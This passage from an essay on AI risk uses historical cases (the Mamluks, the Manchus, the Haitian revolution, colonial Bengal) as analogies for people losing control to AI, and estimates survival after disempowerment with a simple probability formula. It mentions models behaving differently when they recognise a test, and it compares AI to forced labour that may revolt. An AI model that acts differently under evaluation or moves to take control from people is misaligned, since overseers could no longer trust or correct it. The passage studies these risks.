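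The closest precedents are rulers who recruited the force that later replaced them. Sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them as loyal soldiers, known as Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan's heir and took the throne, which they held for more than 250 years. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts a similar case in China, where a Ming general facing a rebellion opened a pass in the Great Wall to the Manchus in 1644. They helped him defeat the rebels and then founded their own dynasty.

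The sultans chose their soldiers as children and controlled their whole education, but this did not keep the sultans' family in power. Unlike the sultans, developers can inspect the mind they are training and test a thousand copies of it, although their methods are imperfect and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Many rulers kept slave soldiers for generations without losing power to them, so the Mamluks are a warning rather than a typical case.

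People differ in how much influence they have over AI. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, write the first rules for the leading AI systems. For most of the world, AI therefore does come from outside, with rules written by others. A farmer in Bolivia has about as much say in those rules as a farmer in Bengal had in the East India Company's charter.

Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, reverses the analogy by treating AI systems as the exploited party. He thinks they may be becoming so capable that using them has "disturbing echoes" of imperialism and colonialism, even if they never think as people do. He would like alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to help machines understand what they are rather than enslave them. Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests that can be harmed. But in Degroot's comparison, humans are the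 ones who want labour, and forced labour has sometimes led to revolts. In Haiti, enslaved people did nearly all the work and greatly outnumbered the colonists. They won their freedom and then independence, and in 1804 the new government killed most of the French who remained.

### When the survival rate carries over

The history of contact shows many ways people lose control to a stronger party. They sign agreements whose meaning later changes, hire protectors they cannot dismiss, and help a newcomer against an older enemy. Each of these could happen with AI systems or their owners, and none requires a plan to harm anyone. In this respect, the historical cases are better analogies for disempowerment by AI than for extinction.

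It does not follow that people would survive disempowerment by AI as often as they survived conquest. Let r be the chance that the main reasons for survival still hold, s the chance of surviving if they do, and u the chance of surviving if they don't. Then, once people have lost control,

P(survival) = r × s + (1 − r) × u

History gives some idea of s but almost none of u, because every conqueror on record was human. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 90% and r is 30%. The first term is then 27%, and the total could be anything from 27% to 97%, depending on u. Someone who gives 90% as the total is therefore assuming that r is close to 1 or that u is about as high as s.

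Forecasters can narrow the range only by studying AI itself: how long machines will depend on human work, whether people will keep control of the courts and police that protect their property, and whether developers can reliably make AI systems care about people. The survival of the Tlaxcalans and the Bengalis is good evidence about rulers who wanted soldiers and taxes, but much weaker evidence about an AI system that could do without both.
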